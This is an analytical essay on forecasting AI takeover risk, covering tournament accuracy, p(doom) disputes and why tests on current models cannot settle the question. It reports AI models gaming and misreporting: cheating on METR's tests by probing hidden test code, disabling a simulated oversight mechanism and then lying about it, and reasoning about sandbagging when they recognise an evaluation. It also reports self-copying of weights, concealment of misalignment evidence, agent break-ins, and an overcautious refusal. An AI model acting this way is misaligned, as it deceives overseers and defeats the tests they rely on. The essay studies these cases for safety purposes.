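Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, which is sensible but hard to achieve in a small field. Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Sarma and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write most of the first draft of their report. None of this shows that their conclusions are wrong, and ignoring everyone with an interest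 in the answer would leave hardly anyone. It makes more sense to judge forecasters by how well they have predicted AI so far.

### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the results with the forecasts from 2022. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

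| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late, and the specialists' was 2030. Models have continued to beat forecasts since then, including one for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

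Across all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the specialists' better forecasts on AI are not enough to show that they understand it better or that we should trust their higher estimates of extinction risk. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the specialists by more. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. The specialists in each field may simply have expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

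Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

Some of the most alarmed forecasters have made the opposite mistake. When the AI Futures Project first graded *AI 2027*, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later grading raised the figure to about 75%. This is fairly good for a detailed scenario, and much closer than the superforecasters came on the Olympiad. However, the project graded its own forecasts, and judging how far the world has moved along a fictional timeline leaves room for interpretation. Its November calculation that events might be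 five months ahead of the scenario relied on METR's very uncertain estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

Public forecasts have also moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's forecasts for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030, even for the version that includes robotics. By July 2026, despite very rapid progress, the forecast for that harder version had moved somewhat later, to October 2032. The forecasters may have had good reasons, but anyone who had expected the dates to keep getting earlier would have been wrong.

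### Would a good record on benchmarks carry over to takeover?

To see whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risk, FRI divided all participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The best short-range forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the worst.

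This means that neither side can use the tournament's results to claim that better forecasters share its view. It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to such questions, because only four of the 38 concerned those AI results, and a few lucky guesses can have a large effect on so small a sample.

There are also good reasons to doubt that accuracy on benchmarks would carry over to estimates of the danger. Someone can predict test scores very well by following trends in computing power without knowing anything about what goals AI systems will have or how governments will respond. The time scales also differ greatly. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question stayed open for 214 days in one large competition that established the superforecasters' reputation. They cite evidence that experts can beat simple historical averages on some political questions over 25 years, but much less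 accurately than over two years.

Rare events also make it hard to judge whose record is better. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009, and one who gave 0.3% gets 0.000009. The specialists' advantage on the Olympiad question is about 0.12 under the same rule, more than a hundred times the gap between those two penalties. A forecaster's overall record will therefore depend almost entirely on ordinary questions, even if the extinction question is the one people care about.

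The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the specialists at 9%. If he does, the superforecasters would have made another large error about the speed of AI.

Such errors should already count against anyone who is confident that very capable AI will arrive late, but they should count much less when judging whether it would try to take over or whether people could stop it. The sceptics in FRI's second project thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, yet they still put the chance of catastrophe close to one in a thousand.

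## Why can tests on today's systems not settle the question?

Many sceptics say demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, so it seems natural to test how dangerous AI systems are. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the results of such tests for governments, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. On loss of control, they concluded that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

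They explain that a system would have to combine deception, long-term planning and resistance to shutdown over a long period in the real world. Researchers had seen only crude versions of these abilities in laboratories. One model, told to reach its goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about what it had done. Another copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. But agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require.

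The review covers evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it already look dated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days and got past many obstacles. The review's conclusion still seems right, since those agents were far from able to resist everyone who might stop them. But it is based on the limits of present systems, so it will stop being reassuring once a system overcomes them.

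Bengio and colleagues also report that experts disagree widely on how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Others consider even human extinction plausible. The disagreement comes from different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. Tests on today's systems give only indirect evidence about any of these.

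Experts have also continued to disagree despite a lot of new evidence. The first version of the review, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), described the likelihood of extreme failures as highly contentious and warned that expert opinion "cannot replace research". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed missing research, including studies of whether alignment becomes easier or harder as AI grows more capable. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still found too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour of today's systems would lead to a loss of control.

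The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may commit itself to measures that don't work, while "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". The dilemma is especially hard for a takeover, because there might be no conclusive evidence that one is possible until it happens.

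### Eleven hours or 270

Tests can't settle the question partly because the best models are outgrowing them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

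The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate for Sol is at least 24 times the lowest. A 24-fold improvement would take about 13 months at the fastest of METR's doubling times and about two and a half years at the slowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

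None of the three rules is clearly right. Cheating takes some skill, but not the skill the task is meant to test, so counting it as a success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit rises to more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

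METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. That seems reasonable, but a trend is least useful for noticing when a model departs from it.

Longer tasks with better protection against cheating would help, but they take a long time to prepare. To find out how long people need for a task that takes a working year, someone has to spend a year on it. If horizons kept growing as they have since 2023, the best model's horizon would be about seven times as long by the time that person finished.

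Even an exact time horizon would not tell us whether a model could carry out a takeover, because a model with a one-week horizon might still complete a much longer project by splitting it into short tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving discussed a related argument from Rohin Shah, a former colleague of his at Google DeepMind. Shah was somewhat reassured that developers mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be a useful strategy. Irving replied that a model might spend a week writing a plan that takes years, then carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week, correcting errors along the way. He accepts that models may turn out to be too bad at long-term planning for this to work.

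### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with testing behaviour is that the model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than it would elsewhere.

Bengio and colleagues reproduce two examples from a 2025 study of OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 had to answer questions about dangerous subjects after learning that a high score might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. Its chain of thought included questions about whether this was an alignment test and whether it should deliberately do badly so that its developers would deploy it. In the other, researchers gave o3 unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. Its reasoning included the suspicion that it was being tested for this.

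These are selected passages, so they show that a model can recognise a test but not how often it does. They also come from rather artificial tests, which are easier to recognise. But Bengio and colleagues found that in some experiments leading models had begun to recognise tests reliably. In others, models scored lower on ability tests when told that a high score would restrict their use.

A simple example shows how much recognition can weaken a test. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that safe models always pass a certain kind of test while dangerous ones fail half the time. One pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 33%, and ten passes on independent tests lower it to about 0.1%.

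Now suppose that four out of five dangerous models recognise all such tests and behave well in them. Ten passes should then lower your estimate only to 44%, and further passes on the same kind of test would hardly change it, because they can only rule out dangerous models that don't recognise the tests.

Training models not to behave badly in tests, like training them against a monitor, risks teaching them to hide bad behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising bad behaviour can teach a model to evade monitoring, and Christiano says that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

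METR was fairly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because a company that notices cheating and concealment would probably also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. In one of the incidents OpenAI reported, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

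The reasoning is sound, but a list of the faults a company has found can't show how many it has missed. When METR published its assessment on 26 June, OpenAI had not yet noticed the Medicare break-in, which had happened eight days earlier.

If visible faults show that a model is misaligned and a clean record shows that it is hiding its faults, no test can count in the model's favour. METR avoids this problem by treating visible faults as bad news about the model but good news about the monitoring. A clean record could also be good news if researchers could check separately that the model was not hiding faults.

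### Evidence that developers collect and grade

Most of the evidence about the leading models comes from the companies that make them. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* noted that economic incentives may bias private companies' findings about their own systems, and called for more evidence from independent evaluators. Even an honest company can be biased, because hope for a good result can influence which tests it runs, how long it keeps looking for a problem and how bad a result has to be before it delays a product.

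In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI rates its own models on its Preparedness Framework, for which it also devised the categories and set the thresholds. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, but judges that none of them reaches "High" in AI self-improvement.

The first two ratings required stronger safeguards, so OpenAI does not always choose the rating that is most convenient for it. But the third rating is harder for outsiders to check. METR agreed that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level, in self-improvement. It did not publish a judgement on whether Sol reached "High", and part of its evidence came from OpenAI.

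METR's independence also had limits. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

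On the other hand, OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited chain of thought and told it about embarrassing incidents inside the company. Outsiders who refused all such agreements would know much less. But the public has to trust METR's account of evidence that nobody else can examine, and METR has to trust that OpenAI supplied the right evidence.

METR also tested mainly what Sol could do, rather than what it might try to do, because METR thinks lack of ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. Independent evaluation has therefore focused so far on models' lack of ability, which is likely to be the first reason for reassurance to disappear.

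### Why Irving expects the disputes to stay open

Better tests and independent testers could reduce all of these problems. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligence, thinks a deeper problem would remain. He expects a "phase shift" when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and all the available data come from before that shift.

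He expects the shift because developers have to recognise good work to reward it. At present people can usually tell, with some effort, whether a model has done what they wanted. Once a model's work is too advanced for them to follow, they may reward work that only looks good. Companies plan to have AI systems help supervise other AI systems, but the quality of that supervision depends on whether the supervising systems are honest and competent.

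Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mainly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well not to make racist remarks. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism when it answered questions, but it would readily write horribly racist poems. The model had apparently learned to avoid racism only when answering questions, not in general as the team had intended.

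One reply is that Sparrow was a weak model, and that a more capable one would apply the rule to poems too. Irving agrees that generalisation may improve with ability. But he recalls that when he asked the much newer Claude Fable about his rental contract, it refused because it treated the question as something like a cyberattack. These two examples are only anecdotes, and in the second the model was too cautious rather than badly behaved, but they show that developers can still be surprised by where a model applies what it has learned.

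A system can also understand a rule without following it. A superintelligence would understand that people don't want it to take over. Greater ability would make misunderstandings rarer, but would not by itself make the system care about what people meant.

Irving also doubts that small faults will stay small. He thinks limited ability may explain why models that cheat on tests have not tried anything worse, a fact some people find reassuring. He sees no strong reason why a slightly misaligned model would start behaving well once it had the power to do something terrible.

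In his TIME essay, Irving concludes that the fundamental disputes about AI safety will probably stay open until it is too late to change course. He expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports that Irving does not expect his estimate of the danger to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity has either survived or not.

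This is a stronger prediction than it may seem. To go from 50% to 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely if humanity is going to survive as if it is not. He is predicting that all the research done before the decisive moment, taken together, will not be that informative. In the earlier example, test results could bring the estimate down to 10% only if at most about one in nine dangerous models recognised the tests, and nobody can currently show that this will be true of systems that don't exist yet.

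If Irving is right that experiments on weaker systems reveal little about superintelligence, then the break-ins and deceptions of 2026 also reveal little about it. He does use them as evidence, saying that such behaviour could go very wrong if it grew with ability, but he does not claim that it will. His argument supports great uncertainty, which is consistent with his 50%, but not near certainty of disaster.

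gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a debate between Irving and Yudkowsky at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky suggested that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of today's institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Both men are far more worried than most researchers and have studied the problem for years, yet the available evidence has not led them to agree even on how hard it is.

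### Each model as a test of the next

The main reply to Irving is that developers can go in small steps and check after each generation how well their methods carried over. According to Irving, Amodei took a similar view when the two disagreed about this at OpenAI around 2018 or 2019. Amodei argued that if developers trained a model to behave well and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise.

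Since then, models have become much more capable without becoming obviously more malicious, which is some support for Amodei. Irving accepts that this is "a little bit of positive evidence". Claude Sonnet 5 also partly repaired the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which is further evidence, at least for faults that people can already measure.

The reply is also right that "human level" is not a single threshold. AI surpassed the best people at chess decades ago and recently in parts of mathematics and programming, but it remains weaker elsewhere. There may therefore be many small shifts instead of one large one, and researchers can study the early ones. For example, they could test whether a model becomes less honest about a subject once it knows more about it than the person checking its answers.

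But the early shifts may be the easy ones, because AI has advanced fastest where people or programs can check the result. People have no similar way to check whether a plan to reorganise a country's electricity supply will leave them in control of it ten years later. Good results in mathematics would therefore be weak evidence about supervision where no such check exists.

Experiments with people show how supervision can fail when the supervisor does not know the right answer. When Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates in which two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. The hope was that the honest debater would win by pointing out the other's mistakes. Barnes fixed flaws in the rules until she found one she could not fix. A debater could win with a long, complicated and false argument in which neither side could find the error.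 The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the other would reply that an opponent who really knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

The same could happen when one AI system checks another, even if the checker is honest. This is one method developers may rely on for later systems, but present models are not yet good enough to show whether it would fail in this way. Irving says that their arguments fall apart after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can debate for hours.

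The reply also assumes that people can repair whatever faults each generation of systems reveals. They can repair cheating and clumsy break-ins because they are still there afterwards to do it, but this would not work for the first system able to take over. No earlier system could have shown what it would do with that ability, because none had it. A bank learns something from watching an employee handle small sums for years, but it can't fully test how the employee would act with access to the whole vault and a guaranteed escape.

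So the gradual approach answers Irving fairly well for the next few generations of models, but less well for the generation that matters most. How much less well depends on how much capability grows from one generation to the next. If it grows slowly, each test will closely resemble the next situation, but if AI research accelerates sharply, developers may have to rely on results from a recent model whose capabilities are already several generations behind.

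### Findings that would be informative

Some results could still change a reasonable person's mind. An alarming result is easier to obtain than a reassuring one, because a single clear case of a model pursuing power for its own sake would show that training can produce such a model. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He thinks it differed mainly in that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome or have the ambition to take over completely. If agents in a later incident showed either trait, that incident would be much harder to explain as cheating on a test.

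Developers have records of billions of real tasks, which outside researchers could compare with test results to see whether models behave differently when they do not suspect a test. If models behaved equally well in both, their ability to recognize tests would matter less. But the comparison would still not show how a model would behave in the rare situation where it had a real opportunity to seize power.

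Researchers can also look inside the model. Bengio and colleagues describe early work on interpretability, which examines a network's internal components for signs of concerning behaviour. Researchers could check such a method by training some models to hide a dangerous aim, mixing them with harmless ones and asking a separate team to use the method to tell them apart. If it worked even on models that recognised every behavioural test, a clean record would be much stronger evidence that a model was safe. The method might still fail on a stronger model that represented its aims differently.

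Before training a new model, developers could also publish predictions of how often it would cheat, deceive people or resist correction, and an outside group could check the results. A long run of accurate predictions would be evidence that developers understand how behaviour changes with ability. At present they mostly explain results afterwards, which is much easier. If the predictions suddenly failed as models passed human experts in some field, that would be evidence for Irving's phase shift, and it might come in time to be useful.

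Irving proposes studying obstacles that would appear only with superintelligence, either through small experiments that imitate them or through mathematics. Barnes's debates are one such experiment, because the judge knew less than the debaters, as people would know less than a superintelligence. In mathematics, researchers could try to prove that a method of supervision works in a simplified model. Irving says they currently can't do this for any method in use. He leads an organisation that does such research, so he has an interest in presenting it as important, but a proof that a method works, or that a popular one must fail, would be valuable whoever produced it.

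Scientists working on the atomic bomb settled a question about catastrophe before the first full test. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942 they asked whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it. The first test took place three years later. The article urges people who warn about AI to show the same discipline, and argues that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

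The physicists could calculate the result of an explosion nobody had seen because they had a theory that applied to it. AI researchers have no theory that predicts what a much more capable system will aim for, so they can't yet do the equivalent calculation. The lack of a theory is as much a problem for showing that superintelligence would be safe as for showing that it would not.

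## Does a single probability mean anything here?

Unlike the physicists of 1942, people who give a p(doom) usually cannot show colleagues a calculation behind their answer, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone should act on the number.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use probability estimates of existential risk from AI to guide policy. They gave their reasons in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They reissued it in 2026 with "(still)" added before "too unreliable" in the title and a preface saying that today's estimates are no more rigorous.

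They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they thought such a result would mean little for policy.

Their complaint is about justification. Unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby, a government that restricts what people may build owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if the forecaster can't explain the estimate.

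### Three ways to back up a number

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers, who are the driver's reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual than a Greek exit. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

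A good theory can make up for missing history. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can model how much rarer larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI by assuming that human-level AI needs about as many calculations as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and even if it were right, researchers could not use it to work out whether people could control such an AI.

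That leaves personal judgement as the basis for a probability. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave answers too close to zero to distinguish from it on FRI's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly ordinary speculation, such as that AI might talk the operators of critical systems into giving up control, or that it might leave us alone because it prefers resources in space. They conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

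Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't explain her probability for a rare event can't justify it with a good record either. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One states it. The other never goes below 1%, even when the chance is one in a million. The second is the worse forecaster, but they calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, before the scores were 95% likely to show it.

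Those totals are so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Nobody has a record that long either, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ordinary records can't distinguish a sensible 1% from a wildly inflated one. Repeated inflated estimates of 10% are much easier to detect. If someone correctly gives each of thirty unrelated dangers a 10% chance, there is only about a 4% chance that none of them happens. If none did happen, that would count against her estimate for AI too, but only if AI resembled the other thirty dangers.

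### Inventions, successors and false alarms

Scott Alexander argues in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the estimated danger depends heavily on which past events AI is compared to. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a base rate of about 0% for AI. But there have been about a dozen cases in which an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*. Alexander says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a base rate of about 100%.

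A third answer draws on past predictions of doom. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, recalls growing up with warnings about overpopulation, acid rain, the ozone hole and nuclear war. Many of the direst predictions did not come true, so one might expect predictions of an AI catastrophe to fail too.

Each comparison has obvious faults. An invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it, so survivors would find no such cases however dangerous inventions were. *Homo habilis* did not design its successor or test it before release, and it is unclear how much the successors contributed to the extinctions. Some of the doomsday predictions failed because people acted on them. Governments largely dealt with the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol, for example, and Nielsen thinks the world only just escaped a large nuclear war. He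 himself takes the danger from AI seriously.

The problem remains even if we combine the comparisons. A traditional correction for small samples adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which turns the inventions' 0 out of 100 into about 1% and the successors' 12 out of 12 into about 93%. Someone who gives the inventions 90% of the weight and the successors 10% gets an overall risk of about 10%. With weights of 99% and 1%, the risk is about 2%. The history is the same, so the difference comes entirely from how closely the person thinks AI resembles a new species, which past frequencies can't determine.

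### What a personal probability is good for

In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander defends giving numbers anyway. He treats a probability as a statement of how strongly someone believes something after weighing what they know. If an adviser tells a space agency that a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 is "unlikely", the agency can't tell whether that means 5% or 25%, and it might plan differently for each. Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars, but still thinks a number is the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion.

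He also argues that people can be good at estimating probabilities even for events that happen only once. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a particular president will be impeached. That president's term won't be repeated, but the team can make many such forecasts about different events, and Alexander says that about 17% of the things it calls 17% likely do happen. An oil trader would do better using the team's numbers than guessing.

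Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a unique event can in principle have a probability, and that good forecasters have shown real skill in politics. But they deny that this skill carries over to forecasting extinction from AI, so examples from politics can't settle the disagreement.

Another reply is that people who refuse to estimate the risk still have to make decisions that depend on it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether it is worth paying into a pension. Anyone who keeps paying is betting that they will have a retirement, even if they never estimate the odds. Similarly, a government that lets companies train whatever they like is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, has written that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But even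 she finds some numbers more believable than others, since she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

However, neither choice reveals a precise probability. Paying into a pension makes sense whether someone puts the risk at 10% or 0.01%, so it shows only that their estimate is not extremely high.

A single number also leaves out how much evidence supports it. Alexander points out that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you know is biased without knowing which way. The difference matters a great deal for deciding what to do next, although he thinks leaving it out is harmless because anyone who cares about the evidence can ask. If the biased coin has either two heads or two tails, you can predict every later toss after seeing one, whereas seeing the fair coin land doesn't help you predict its next toss. Similarly, two people who both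 give AI a 10% risk might disagree about whether to pay for more research because only one of them expects it to change her mind.

People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* accepts such percentages as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence, unlike the odds in a lottery.

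### Keeping score when nobody is left

Tetlock holds forecasters to account by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans.

If ten identical planets each had a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance, and one planet died, the forecasters would be perfectly calibrated. But each of the nine survivors would see only a 10% forecast and no extinction. A lone survivor would see the same thing if the true risk had been 90% and the other nine planets had died. Because surviving forecasters never observe an extinction, nobody can use the results to show that their extinction forecasts are calibrated, and whoever gave extinction the lowest probability will always have the best score.

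Unlike human extinction, an AI takeover might leave survivors who could work out who had been right about the risk. But the AI systems in control might prevent them from doing much with that knowledge.

One way around the problem is to reward forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. FRI's tournament used this method for its distant questions. In tests on topics such as Covid-19 policy, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works here. If more effort doesn't bring forecasters closer to the truth, the easiest way for them to predict one another is to start from the last published median, so their estimates could converge without becoming more accurate.

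Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tests forecasts on smaller disasters. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The smaller losses are easier to observe, and he thinks we might learn something from them about the larger ones.

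This resembles how scientists use small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones. The method works for asteroids because the same physics applies at every size. AI losses may not follow one pattern at every size, because people can usually stop a system that commits fraud or crashes a power grid, while a takeover requires a system they can't stop. The project could show which forecasters understand accidents and misuse, but it would be a weaker test of their takeover forecasts.

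### Are the percentages unscientific?

Khlaaf's demand that claims about AI doom be open to disproof applies to the percentages too. Scripps News compares the doom forecasts with Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years, which anyone can check by looking at whether he has a working vehicle, a lander or a base. Xing accepts vague arguments in casual conversation but says legislation needs measurable evidence.

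No single outcome can disprove a claim of 10%, whether the claim is about AI takeover or rain tomorrow. We trust weather forecasters only because they make hundreds of such forecasts. Claims close to certainty are easier to test. A flourishing humanity a century from now would be strong evidence against Yampolskiy's 99.9%, while only a catastrophe could count heavily against LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%. Khlaaf's standard is therefore as much a problem for people who are sure of safety as for people who fear disaster.

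Abbass dismisses the percentages as unscientific, but he also told AFP that "the situation is still controllable", Gulf News reported. That is also a judgement about the future, and leaving out a number does not make it easier to test. Abbass still wants governments to regulate AI and adapt quickly as it develops, so one can reject every p(doom) and still think action is needed.

### An unknown risk is not a small one

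The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where there are no odds to know. Researchers now speak of deep uncertainty when informed people can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or both, and AI takeover fits that description. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* attributes many misunderstandings about AI risk to Knight's distinction. Some people use a probability to report what they believe about an unprecedented event, while others regard any such claim as unjustifiable.

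The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody could foresee the effects of fire or the printing press, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He regards existential risk as one distant possibility among many and thinks "we should take the plunge". Alexander objects that ignorance is no reason to expect a good outcome. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody could predict what would happen, but few people would conclude that it was safe. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not help either, because some are far more plausible than others.

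Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to say 50%. It has a similar weakness, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, just as it did with the aliens. If the three possible outcomes are that AI takes over, that people use AI to kill everyone, or that neither happens, they can't all have a 50% chance. Alexander thinks we know too much about AI for the rule to apply, since we know, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world.

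Ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate either. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* remarked that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. If you can't decide between a model that puts the risk at 10% and one that puts it at 0.01%, giving them equal weight produces about 5%. To get below 0.1%, you would have to be about 99% sure that the first model is wrong. Someone who puts the risk at 99% also has to be nearly certain that every reassuring model is wrong.

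Narayanan and Kapoor have some trouble with this themselves. They argue that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

The risk also depends on what people do about it. For this reason, Nielsen finds the phrase "probability of doom" misleading, and he became frustrated with people at AI companies who used it as if their own decisions didn't affect the outcome. With an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such clear baseline, because making a system do what its owner wants is also part of making a good product. One forecaster might say 2% because he expects strict regulation, and another might say 10% because she expects none, even if they agree about everything else. As a commenter on Hanania's article pointed out, a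 low forecast is no argument against regulation if the forecaster was already counting on it.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A decision-maker may not need to know the probability itself, only whether it is above a certain level. Let p be the chance of the disaster, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of a precaution and r the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The precaution lowers the chance of disaster by rp, so on average it saves rpL. That is more than it costs when

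p > C/(rL)

If the precaution costs 0.1% of the loss and removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1% (0.001/0.1). The table shows how the threshold changes with the precaution's cost and effectiveness.

| Cost as a share of the loss | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
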